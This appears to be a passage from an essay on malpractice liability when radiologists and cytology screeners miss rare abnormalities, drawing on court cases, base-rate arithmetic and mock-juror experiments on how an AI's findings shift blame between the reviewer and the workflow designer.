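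In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the English Court of Appeal considered the cases of three women who developed cancer after screeners had reported their cervical smears as negative. The court asked what was on the slides, whether a screener using reasonable care could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the slide negative. The last two questions closely match the distinction between stopping a search too early and demanding too much evidence. The court upheld the judgment for the women and approved the view that a screener should not report a smear as negative unless she is absolutely confident that it is. In signal detection terms, that requires a very low criterion for flagging a smear, which leads to more false alarms.

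A known miss rate helps the reviewer's defence, but it matters less than how hard the particular tumour was to find. Suppose careful readings miss 30% of cancers, careless readings miss 60%, and one reading in ten is careless. Among 1,000 scans with cancer, there would be 270 careful misses and 60 careless ones. A randomly chosen miss would then have an 18% chance of being careless, well short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. But if the tumour was so clear that careful readings would miss it 2% of the time and careless ones 40%, there would be 18 careful misses and 40 careless ones, and the chance of carelessness would rise to 69%.

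Hindsight distorts that judgement. An expert witness who examines a scan for a lawsuit usually knows that somebody missed something on it, so she searches as if prevalence were close to 100%. Radiologists in the Boston mammography study missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but seven of those were found by all six readers in the later sitting. Six experts could honestly have testified that each of the seven was plain to see, and still have misled the court about how hard they were to find in the clinic.

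A fairer test would mix the disputed scan with ordinary ones and give them all to radiologists who don't know about the lawsuit. The set would have to be very large, or cancer would be more common in it than in real screening. At 1% prevalence, each radiologist would have to read about 100 scans for a fair test of the disputed one.

If a reviewer and her colleagues all work behind the same AI at the same pace, they may all miss the same things, and her miss will look normal compared with theirs. Courts don't always accept normal practice as a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. That reasoning suits a hospital that could have planted test cases or slowed the work, but it is harder to apply to a radiologist who could do neither.

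### What mock jurors make of the AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's answer affects blame. In their 2025 experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that an AI had found it.

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In that situation, 72.9% sided against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software. Overlooking something an AI had caught could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI, according to Bernstein in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), published by his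 university, Brown.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* explains that the researchers used the false omission rate and the false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are false). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI more harshly, but that this information reduced the effect.

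Jurors have some reason to care about false alarms. In the mammography example at the start, 28 of every 29 flagged scans were healthy, so a radiologist who dismissed a flag would usually be right, but that doesn't show whether she looked carefully at the scan in dispute. A low false omission rate is even weaker evidence of her care, because it falls whenever cancer becomes rarer. Lawyers could also pick whichever true figure helps their side. The patient's lawyer could say that the AI in that example catches 90% of cancers, and the radiologist's lawyer could say that fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct.

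In a later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong answer both times.

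One possible reason is that a second review looks diligent. It can also be useful, since Kunar's volunteers found more cancers when they searched each scan before seeing the software's marks. But jurors who read a short description can't tell a careful second search from a quick glance, and a hospital might add the glance mainly to protect itself in court. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said such findings could help hospitals weigh the costs and benefits of a workflow.

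Both experiments measured how individuals reacted to short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together. Every case also involved a missed abnormality, so the results can't show how participants would have judged the same conduct if the scan had been normal.

### The reviewer or whoever designed the workflow

One argument for holding the reviewer responsible is that she is often the last person who can stop a particular error. She can open the file, check the citation or ask a colleague. Evidence that people often miss rare targets doesn't excuse a lawyer who approves a brief without reading it. A reviewer who faced no consequences would also have less reason to make the effort. The experiments with rewards showed that people search differently when the stakes change.

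The threat of a lawsuit is a crude incentive, though, because it punishes misses much more than false alarms. It should make reviewers report more, which helps patients only up to a point. It is also unlikely to prevent lapses of attention, since urging Mackworth's observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Extra care also takes time. If one case in 3,600 contains a target, an extra minute on every case adds 60 hours of review per target. Even if that minute raised the hit rate by 20 percentage points, each additional target found would take 300 hours. If her employer doesn't allow that time, a reviewer can hardly be careless for not spending it.

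Whoever designs the workflow decides how much time the reviewer has, how rare her targets are, and whether she sees the AI's answer before she looks. An organization can also measure miss rates over thousands of cases, while one reviewer may never learn of her own misses. Making the organization responsible would give it a reason to collect those figures and act on them. Employers often already pay for their employees' negligence, but that doesn't help a patient if every individual was reasonably careful and the workflow was at fault.

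This approach has its own problems. An AI workflow can find more cancers overall but miss some that the old workflow would have caught. The women whose cancers were missed can sue, while those who benefited seldom know it. If courts considered only the missed cancers, hospitals might keep a worse workflow because it was familiar. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible, since a hospital may set the pace while the AI's maker sets the cut-off. In American cytology, the maker states the workload limit for its own device, and a higher limit makes the device easier to sell.

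It seems fairest to hold reviewers responsible for what they can choose, such as following the procedure and passing on cases they doubt, and to hold organizations responsible for the miss rate their arrangements produce. The cytology rules already partly do this. Bredt told Paxton that when a screener exceeds her daily limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide she read that day, even if no one has found a mistake.
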